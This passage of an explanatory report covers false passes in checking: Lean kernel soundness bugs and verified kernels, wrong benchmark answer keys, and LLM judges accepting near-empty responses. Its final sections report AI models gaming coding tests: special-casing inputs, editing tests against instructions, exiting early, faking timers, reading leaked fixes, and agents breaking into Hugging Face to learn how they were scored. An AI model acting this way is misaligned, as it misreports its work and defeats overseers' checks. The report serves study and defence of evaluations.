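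Kernels can also make the same mistake without sharing code. Nine Arena entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same one, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, whose name suggests it involves the recursors of nested inductive types. Judging by their names, the six belong to four projects. If each project's few mistakes were scattered at random over the 97 tests, the chance that all four would share one would be well under one in a thousand. More likely, this part of Lean's logic is hard to implement, and separate teams get it wrong in the same place. The official kernel and nanoda, which both accepted August's bogus proof about propositions, may be another example.

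A failure rate of one in a thousand applies only to proofs that weren't chosen to fool the kernel. An attacker who knows a usable bug can exploit it every time, so the risk depends on the chance of finding such a bug in each kernel. If a search succeeds against one kernel with probability 0.9 and against the other with probability 0.5, and the two outcomes are independent, the attacker can get past both 45% of the time, far more often than one in a million.

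The second kernel still makes the attack harder. Both kernels read the same file, and a declaration that exploits a bug in the first will normally fail in the second. The Collatz file passed both only because the two bugs it exploited happened to be compatible. With each extra kernel, an attack needs one more program to accept the same bad declaration.

Exporting the proof to a clean process stops three of the summer's seven definite soundness bugs in the official kernel, and a current nanoda catches three of the other four. Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the last one, so the checks together would probably have stopped all seven. But people found these bugs by searching the official kernel. An attacker who has to get past every kernel would search them all, and Stérin's search in March had already turned up two proofs of `False` in nanoda.

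Extra kernels also raise false alarms. Lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 proofs that the Arena labels valid. One of them, `navier-stokes-euler`, is apparently OpenAI's result on fluids, and nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel all accept it. The Arena counts this as lean4lean's mistake, but for a proof of that size, the label presumably rests largely on other kernels having accepted it. When one kernel rejects a proof that others accept, somebody should find the declaration that failed instead of going with the majority.

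### Paulson's objection to stored proofs

Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, has a more basic objection to Lean's approach. In July 2026, five days after Kumar published the Collatz disproof, Paulson argued that proof assistants don't need to store proofs for a second program to check, and that those that do have ended up with overly complicated kernels.

His alternative goes back to the 1970s, when Robin Milner designed the programming language ML for building proof assistants. In this tradition, which includes HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle, a theorem is a value of a protected type. A simplified kernel might offer this to the rest of the program:

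```
type thm
val assume       : term -> thm
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
```

The function `assume` takes a statement A and returns the theorem that A follows from A. `modus_ponens` takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Code outside the kernel cannot create a `thm` in any other way, so every value of that type is a theorem, and the program doesn't need to store its proof.

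The kernels in this tradition also contain less mathematics. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and their recursors. In HOL systems, developers construct these outside the kernel from a few basic principles. To define an inductive type, for example, they turn its definition into an operation on sets and prove that there is a smallest set closed under that operation. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but a mistake causes a proof to fail rather than introducing a contradiction.

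He also says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and notes that nanoda also accepted the bad proof in the Collatz case. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that doesn't start when it's needed.

De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but deals with several of the same questions. He argues that one of the main advantages of proof terms is that the kernel can run separately from the untrusted code that produced the proof. He also points to nanoda, which caught every mistake that Selsam reported in July.

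Paulson is right about the complexity of the kernel. The summer's bugs clustered in the code for inductive types, which HOL kernels don't contain, and the Lean FRO has in effect accepted his point by starting to simplify its kernel. But he goes too far when he blames the stored proofs. Lean's kernel is large because of the logic its designers chose. Metamath, another proof assistant, stores every step of every proof and still has some of the smallest checkers.

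His claim about external checkers still seems historically accurate. None of the published accounts of the summer's bugs describes anyone discovering a bug in the official kernel because nanoda rejected a proof. But a second kernel can still be useful. According to the 4.34.0 release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda and a newer checker, lean-inductive-models, would each have stopped both exploits for the remembered equalities.

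De Moura has the better argument on isolation, at least for submissions that nobody has read. In a HOL system, a proof is a program that runs next to the kernel, and the protection depends on the programming language keeping the type `thm` closed. Once a proof is exported, the reviewer doesn't have to run the submitter's program. Some bugs survive an export, though, and the Lean Language Reference relies on additional checkers such as nanoda to guard against them.

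De Moura and Paulson don't really disagree about metaprogramming. De Moura was answering people who wanted to restrict it in Lean, which Paulson doesn't propose. HOL users write programs that build proofs all the time.

Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Candle's correctness proof covers the machine code that runs, because a verified compiler produces that code. This is good advice for a new project in which a false pass would do serious harm, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has just received a proof in Lean. Most AI-written proofs in mathematics now arrive in Lean, whose library contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

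### What a verified kernel proves

Con-leche is the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and has a finished proof of consistency. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. `False` has no proofs, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which is impossible. So con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, whatever trick the proof uses, as long as the program runs as written.

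The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, addressed this assumption in October 2026 by pointing mathematicians to a 1997 paper by B. Werner on translating between set theory and type theory. Standard set theory translates into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. A version of that type theory translates back into set theory with extra axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets too large to construct from smaller ones in the usual ways. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore also be a contradiction in a slightly extended set theory, which would concern many more people than Lean's users.

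This is a good reason to trust Lean's logic, but all the summer's kernel bugs were programming mistakes, and a translation between theories cannot rule those out. Con-leche's proof connects the theory to the kernel's code. It builds on a model that Mario Carneiro worked out for Lean's own version of type theory.

The proof did not make con-leche slow. In October de Moura reported that it checked all of Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and in about 100 seconds with eight threads. By late November the Arena listed it at about half the official kernel's processor time, 17.0 minutes against 33.7, calculated from the number of instructions. The November figures come from newer software, so the change may have several causes.

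Con-leche is less complete than the official kernel. It declines six of the Arena's valid tests, including a large development called `cedar`, so it won't be able to check some projects.

### The compiler, and a second verified kernel

The consistency proof is about con-leche's source code. Lean's compiler turns that code into the program that runs, which also relies on Lean's runtime and a library for large numbers. The short Fermat proof from Trail of Bits exploited a fault at this level. A similar fault in a function that con-leche uses would make its verdicts unreliable even though the consistency proof would still be valid.

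Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, was used to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime bugs could make both kernels accept an invalid proof only if Lean and Rust each had a suitable bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

Con-ron provides a second check on the compiler but not on the logic. It uses the same algorithm as con-leche, so it would share any mistake that con-leche's consistency proof had missed. To check the logic independently, a reviewer still needs nanoda or another kernel with a separate design.

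### Can Lean check the proof of its own checker?

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. If that kernel has a bug and the proof relies on it, the proof does not guarantee anything. This worry is reasonable, particularly because AI models wrote the proof.

Other kernels can largely settle whether a fault in the official kernel explains the result. The Arena uses an export of the con-leche project as one of its valid tests, and most entries, including nanoda, accept it. If the export contains the consistency proof, as its 669 MB size suggests, a fault in the official kernel alone can't explain the result. Con-leche also accepts the export, but this adds very little evidence because a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself.

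People also have to read the theorem, because running more kernels cannot establish whether "has a model" means the same thing in the Lean code as in a textbook. Any other formal statement has the same problem, but here one careful reading serves everyone who later uses con-leche.

Lean4lean is to become the third verified kernel. As of August 2026, its consistency proof did not cover inductive types, and in October de Moura expected the whole verification to take a few more months. Carneiro reported in *Lean4Lean* that it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The two kernels use nearly the same algorithm, which makes lean4lean a weaker second opinion but also means that anyone who tries to verify it is likely to run into the official kernel's mistakes.

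### When a proof is too large to recheck

All these tools work from a complete export, and exports are big. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of source code. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, its export has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 GB.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib. A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million, about 20 times as many as Mathlib. If resource use grows in proportion to size, the Courtade–Kumar export would take up around 118 GB, and the official kernel would need about 11 hours of processor time and 200 GB of memory to check it. The fastest kernel in the Arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in the equivalent of 63 seconds, so it might need only 21 minutes for the Courtade–Kumar proof, but still about 100 GB of memory. These figures are rough because AI-written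 code may expand more or less than Mathlib does when Lean exports it.

Eleven hours would be acceptable for a famous theorem that somebody checks once, but it is much less practical for a project that changes every day, because the kernels start from the beginning each time and `--paranoid` runs several of them. De Moura says the current approach doesn't scale to developments of this size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact binary format and on incremental checking, in which a kernel would recheck only what has changed. A binary loader that trusts its input would bring back the weakness that the text export removed.

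Until then, a reviewer who cares about one theorem can export just that theorem and everything it depends on, which can be a small fraction of a large library. This will help much less with Fermat, where most of the 13 million lines presumably support one theorem.

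## Finding errors in answer keys and answer-matching programs

Most questions in AI benchmarks and training sets come with an answer key, which is a reference answer stored by the question's writers. These questions have no formal proof for a kernel to check, so a program or a language model compares each submitted answer with the key. The key can be wrong. A matching program can accept a wrong answer, or reject a right one because it is written differently from the key. A language model acting as judge can approve a response only because it has the form of a solution.

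### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a test has 200 questions and 12 of them have a wrong key. A perfect solver never reproduces an error, so it scores at most 188, or 94%. If a model scores 194, at most 188 of its points can come from questions with a correct key, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least six times. With N questions, w wrong keys and a score of S, the number of false passes is at least

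S − (N − w).

The true number of false passes can be higher. A model that missed three of the 188 sound questions needs nine false passes to reach 194. A score below 188 can also include false passes, since a model could reach 180 by solving 168 sound questions and matching all 12 wrong keys. The calculation assumes that every question has a single right answer and that the matching program makes no mistakes.

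Wrong keys can also change rankings. A model that solves 183 of the questions with correct keys and matches eight wrong keys scores 191, above the model that solves every question.

### Why a model would match a wrong key

The model may have memorised the key, made the same mistake as the key's author, or guessed which answer the grader would accept.

One test for memorisation is to show a model part of a question and see whether it can complete it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. Qwen's result shows that it had memorised many of the questions, so it may well have memorised the answers too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence, suggests a test that needs no new questions.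 If a model has been repeating the public answers, correcting them should lower its score on the corrected items.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and compared models' scores on those items before and after correction. Models scored between 8% and 20% on the original items and between 43% and 52% on the corrected ones, so they were mostly not reciting the old keys. The passes on the original items were not necessarily all false, because in some items only the question was wrong.

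When a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its written reasoning usually shows it. One HLE question asked about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key's answer was less than 1, on the grounds that different GPU programs round numbers slightly differently. A model could easily make the same mistake through its own reasoning. If so, it will probably repeat the mistake when someone rewords the question or changes the numbers, whereas a memorised answer would no longer fit.

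If a model submits the answer it predicts the grader will accept, its visible reasoning may lead to a different one. Visible reasoning is an incomplete record, so the question is worth rerunning several times with a note that the key may be wrong and that an expert will mark the answer. If the model then switches to the right answer, it probably had that answer the first time.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested several reward models, which score other models' responses. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Skywork's 40 million training examples may have overlapped with the benchmarks' sources, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel say they can't tell which explanation is right from the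 responses alone.

### What recent audits found

In November 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models often misclassify. The five most accurate of 103 models made 42% to 48% of their apparent errors on images flagged as mislabelled. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

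Another audit from that month, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), covers tests in which a model has to apply a written policy. It traces some errors to faulty code that was used both to generate the answer key and to check it, so the check reproduced the same wrong answers.

In September, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks and decide what was at fault in each apparent error:

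| Benchmark | Question or key | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the grader gave no credit because it compares how expressions are written.

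GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, almost entirely because the reviewers removed flawed questions. The model averaged about 96 accepted answers out of 202 before the review and 91 out of 116 after it. Its improvement on CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0% to 87.2%, is better evidence that flaws had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, because the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one.

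On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. This saves expert time and finds correct answers that a grader rejected, but it cannot find false passes. For example, the model that scored 194 out of 200 could have matched six wrong keys and given the right answer to the other six questions with wrong keys. All six of its failures would then be errors in the key. Correcting those six keys would raise its score to 200, although it answered only 194 questions correctly.

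Epoch AI, a research organisation, revised its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. If each error had made a correct solver lose the point, that solver could have scored at most 203 out of 350, or 58%, on the first version, though some errors may have been less serious. The website Digital Applied (2026) reported that scores rose after the revision but the leading models kept broadly the same order. Nearly all the problems are private, which makes it less likely that models have memorised the answers, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of it. Because the problems are private, few outsiders could have noticed the errors.

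Land and Bikel's audit, from May, looked for wrong keys in the answers of 114 models, without having experts solve the questions. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. When the key is wrong, they tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel write the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key as

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. They fitted this curve to each question twice, first with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if the second fit was better.

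GPT-5.4, using several strong models' assessments, labelled the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. This figure therefore measures agreement with other models, not with experts. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

Some of the errors were traced to two older benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU). Later benchmarks had copied the faulty items. By 2025, a re-examination of the original MMLU had already shown that its errors were frequent enough to change how models ranked.

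In February, Zhai and colleagues had sorted all 2,500 HLE items into 668 they confirmed as published, 1,143 they revised and 689 they couldn't settle. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so the 73% of items that were revised or unsettled is not the share of wrong keys. Overall scores rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points. An earlier audit by FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, had estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

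### Programs that compare answers

A matching program typically extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested such programs without marking any answers by hand. Xin rewrote 4,990 keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. A program that rejects one of these rewrites must be wrong.

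Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same library with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another set-up made no mistakes on the rewrites it could read, but gave no verdict on 12.7%. A harness that counts a missing verdict as a wrong answer would lower scores without anyone noticing.

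That last set-up is also the one that accepts answers that are off by one when the key is 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of 0.0001. With a key of one million, it would accept anything within 100. Such a tolerance is reasonable for a measured quantity, but a count should match exactly.

These percentages don't apply directly to benchmark scores, because models don't write answers in all these forms equally often. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based programs on models' actual responses. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers on average. They rejected more right answers from stronger models, whose answers were often more complex.

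Huang and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different checkers. With a rule-based program alone, it averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the program had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%. Fine-tuning that language model made it more accurate at judging a fixed set of responses, but when it was used as a checker in training, the best average was only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the model being trained learned to pass the checker with a single symbol such as `{` or with long stretches of gibberish.

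xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o would have given. The researchers suggest that a misleading response can more easily influence a judge that writes out its reasoning. This is plausible, but the training comparison involves only a few judges.

### Models that approve near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the same weakness when a training run collapsed. The model had started to answer only with openers such as "Solution", and the judge accepted them even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. They then tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions. These responses, which included a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", should all fail.

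| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, so the usual test of a judge gives no warning of this problem.

To train the resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Another remedy, which needs no training, is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt and show it only the response and the answer key. For Qwen2.5-72B, this reduced the share of near-empty responses accepted on the MATH problems from 78.7% to 2.8%. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to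 solve it and then credits the response with its own solution. On general reasoning questions, the share fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the judge often needs to see those questions to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Asking the judge to reason step by step improved some results and worsened others.

Huang and colleagues got a very different result for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted no more than 1.3% of the empty, nonsensical or manipulative responses in their main comparison. The two teams used different prompts, questions and bogus responses. A judge's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt is reported with it.

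Training against known tricks also has limits. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had trained to resist a set of misleading tokens. A new search found other tokens that those judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Some newer set-ups do much better on simple cases. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026) tests a grader based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The grader's instructions are to reject placeholders and, if the selected answer is wrong, to ignore correct arguments elsewhere in the response. It correctly graded 113 of 114 constructed MATH answers, including all six that were off by one. Its only mistakes, on those answers and on a second set of competition problems, were on empty answers, where it got three out of 60 wrong. A single line of code can reject every empty answer, and the researchers' own software does this.

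Answer-matching programs still make mistakes on harder comparisons. *AutoVerifier* (August 2026), a system whose comparison rules people can read and edit, averages 93.05% accuracy on four benchmarks, better than the earlier checkers it was compared with. Part of the difficulty is that whether two answers match can depend on the question. For example, 0.33 is a correct answer for one third if the question asks for two decimal places, but not if it asks for an exact value.

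### How to check a key and its matching program

1. Re-solve the items on which strong models agree with each other and disagree with the key. Experts should do this without seeing the key or the models' answers. The word-meaning study used models to pick out the suspicious minority of 4,917 items and left the decisions to experts. Items that no model solves also deserve a second look. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), such questions went back to their authors. The authors also had to write out full solutions, and in several cases this exposed a wrong answer.

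2. Sample passes as well as failures. If strong models share the author's mistake, they will agree with the wrong key, and the first step will miss it. When six of 194 passes are false, a random sample of 50 has about an 84% chance of including at least one. A clean sample still leaves some doubt. If a fraction u of all passes is false, the chance that n random passes are all genuine is about (1 − u)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. In *VeRA* (2026), experts found no errors in 209 generated variants of competition problems, which puts the limit at 1.4%. But the variants came from only 149 families, each with its own answer program, and counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

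3. Test the matching program on answers whose correct verdict is known. Submit every key to it unchanged, then with harmless changes such as a final full stop, and all of these should pass. Then submit numbers that are off by one, empty answers and the word "Solution", which should all fail. Confirm that the changes actually reach the scorer. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that none of its formatting changes to TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, reached the program that calculated the scores. An auditor could have mistaken this for evidence that formatting makes no difference.

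4. Where possible, derive the key by a second method. *RePro* (2026) keeps a mathematics question only if an automatic prover can prove the reference answer in Lean. The formal statement then needs checking too, since a faulty one can confirm a wrong key. Running the program that generated the key a second time is not a second method.

5. Publish each correction with a version number, a date and a list of the changes. Epoch did this for FrontierMath and kept the first version available. For its separate collection of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that an automatic acceptance appears on the problem's own page, but the headline count goes up only after a mathematician confirms the solution.

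6. Rescore old results from the saved responses, using the same matching program for every model. Where the wording of a question has changed, the models have to answer it again. Report the score on the questions common to both versions separately, so that readers can distinguish corrected marks from a shorter test. Some scores may fall, because a model loses the points it gained by matching wrong keys. If every score rises, it is worth asking whether the reviewers looked at any passes.

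## Finding programs that pass their tests without doing the task

A harness usually grades a program by running it on a few inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. Such tests are a much weaker checker than a proof kernel because they sample only a tiny part of what the program might have to do. They also often run in the same process as the submitted code, so the code can interfere with them.

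### How a wrong program passes

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it. The tests try four years:

```
assert is_leap(2024)
assert is_leap(2000)
assert not is_leap(2023)
assert not is_leap(1900)
```

This submission passes all of them:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
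```

Checking 2028, the next leap year, exposes the false pass because the function returns `False`. The tests are well chosen and cover both century rules, but they didn't catch the problem because whoever wrote the function could see them.

Random inputs would catch this program quickly. Every 400-year cycle has 97 leap years, so the program is wrong on about 24% of years. It would pass ten random tests about 6% of the time and twenty about 0.4% of the time.

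Random tests can miss rare mistakes. A program that omits the century rules is wrong in only three years out of 400, so it would pass 100 random tests 47% of the time. The hand-picked test for 1900 catches this mistake, so a test suite needs both random and hand-picked inputs.

### The tricks on record

Many of the best-documented cases come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which gave AI models coding tasks with tests that no correct program could pass.

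The leap-year function special-cases its tests, meaning that it recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs. GPT-4.1 did this in Sphinx, a tool for writing software documentation. Its code checked for the exact name used in the test and returned the string needed to pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did something similar when a test called a function twice with the same input and required different results. The model added a counter so that the function changed its answer on the second call.

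A model can also change the test. One test in the machine-learning library scikit-learn required two values to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had instructions, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, but it edited this one to require that the values be the same object and added a comment justifying the change.

In a task on the web framework Django, a test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 passed it without changing the tests by wrapping the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string.

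Some submissions stop the run before the tests can fail. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means success. If the submitted code ends the whole process with 0 before the tests have run, a harness that checks only the exit code records a pass. The harness can catch this by counting the tests that finished. Meituan's Lean prover similarly wrote `#exit` before the theorem it was supposed to prove.

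Reading a leaked solution is harder to catch, because the resulting code may be entirely correct and no test of its behaviour can detect where it came from. The tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. In 2025 users noticed that agents were searching the projects' version history for the fixes. A reviewer has to check what the agent read, or remove the later history before the agent starts.

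### Speed tests and the Sakana case

When the task is to make a program faster, the harness has to check the program's output and measure its running time, and a submission can interfere with either. Zhong and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that reports the time, which gave the scoring software false times. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 run of a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a speed task with known flaws, taken from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model didn't alter the timer, but it did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimisations to the inputs used for scoring.

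In the best-known case, from February 2025, Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system in which language models rewrite ordinary machine-learning code as GPU programs and an evolutionary search keeps the fastest. The company claimed that some of these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original code. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and according to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the programs found that some were bogus. By February 24 Sakana had issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

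Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a Stanford benchmark for GPU programs, describes how a program that does nothing can pass. The harness reads the program's output from a region of memory that still holds the correct result, so the comparison succeeds, and the program runs very fast because it does no work. Overwriting that region with meaningless values before each run would expose the trick. The lab also found that some models wrote a GPU program but never called it, and others called a standard library instead of writing a GPU program.

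A reviewer can often reject an impossible speed without reading any code. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with the standard algorithm takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. A chip that performs at most 60 trillion operations a second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds. A submission that reports 0.1 milliseconds skipped the work, used less precise arithmetic than the task allows, or was timed wrongly. A few algorithms need fewer operations, but not close to 20 times fewer at this size.

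### ImpossibleBench

On an ordinary task, someone has to inspect a pass to find out whether it is false. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by using tasks that cannot be passed honestly. Every pass is then false, so the pass rate directly measures q, the chance that an attempt passes without solving the task.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has realistic bugs in large projects, and LiveCodeBench has short programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change alters a single expected value, for example requiring a function to return 3 for an input where the correct answer is 2. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it, so that the function must return both 2 and 3 for the same input. The models were told to follow the written specification and, if the tests contradicted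 it, to stop and explain the problem.

For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that both the original human fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. The final set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

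On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the false-pass rates were:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54% of tasks, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. The models had no tools on those problems and could not edit the test file, which may explain part of the difference.

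The researchers conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. Their data support this only loosely, since both newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. They expected more cheating on harder tasks but found less. Their explanation is that even a shortcut requires the model to understand the code, which takes longer in a difficult project.

Models also differed in how they produced false passes. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their false passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of test changes, altered comparisons, hidden counters and special-casing, each accounting for more than 14% of their false passes. Locking the test file would therefore stop most false passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but far fewer of those by GPT-5 and o3.

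#### What instructions and access limits changed

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the contest problems with conflicting tests. When told to write a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Dropping the demand to pass the tests hardly reduced the cheating. The strictest instructions were to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it. With these, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. None of these prompts made a statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems.

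The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. A written instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it does not replace a harness that blocks the trick.

Hiding the tests reduced false passes to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from changing the tests, but models could still cheat by special-casing or altering comparisons. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

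The researchers also let models end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many ordinary harnesses only let an agent submit or fail, which gives it a reason to submit something.

#### Do the results carry over to ordinary tasks?

A pass on these tasks is always false, but it isn't always deliberate. In one Django task, the fix was supposed to prefer a new setting over a deprecated one, but the altered test passed only if the code preferred the deprecated one. Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified this as backward compatibility. It may have misunderstood the task.

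The rates on impossible tasks also don't transfer directly to ordinary ones, because a model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat on it. False passes do still occur on ordinary tasks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, which criticises impossible tasks as artificial, reports false passes on GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. *EvilGenie* (2025) found explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on programming problems, more often when the problem was ambiguous. Impossible tasks give an exact count of false passes, though under artificial conditions. On realistic tasks, someone has to judge whether each pass is false.

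### From METR's 2025 findings to the newest rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. One task was especially easy to cheat on because a submission could copy the baseline model's weights instead of producing its own. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a software engineer's one-week attempt to repeat the finding on that task. In one set of ten runs, seven looked like genuine attempts. Ten runs are too few to contradict METR, but a single figure for a model does not show the large differences between tasks and set-ups.

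When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The models in these 2025 studies are several generations old. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give rates on a separate set of impossible coding problems. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the April card, and from the website All Things How.

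| Model | No extra instruction | Instructed not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
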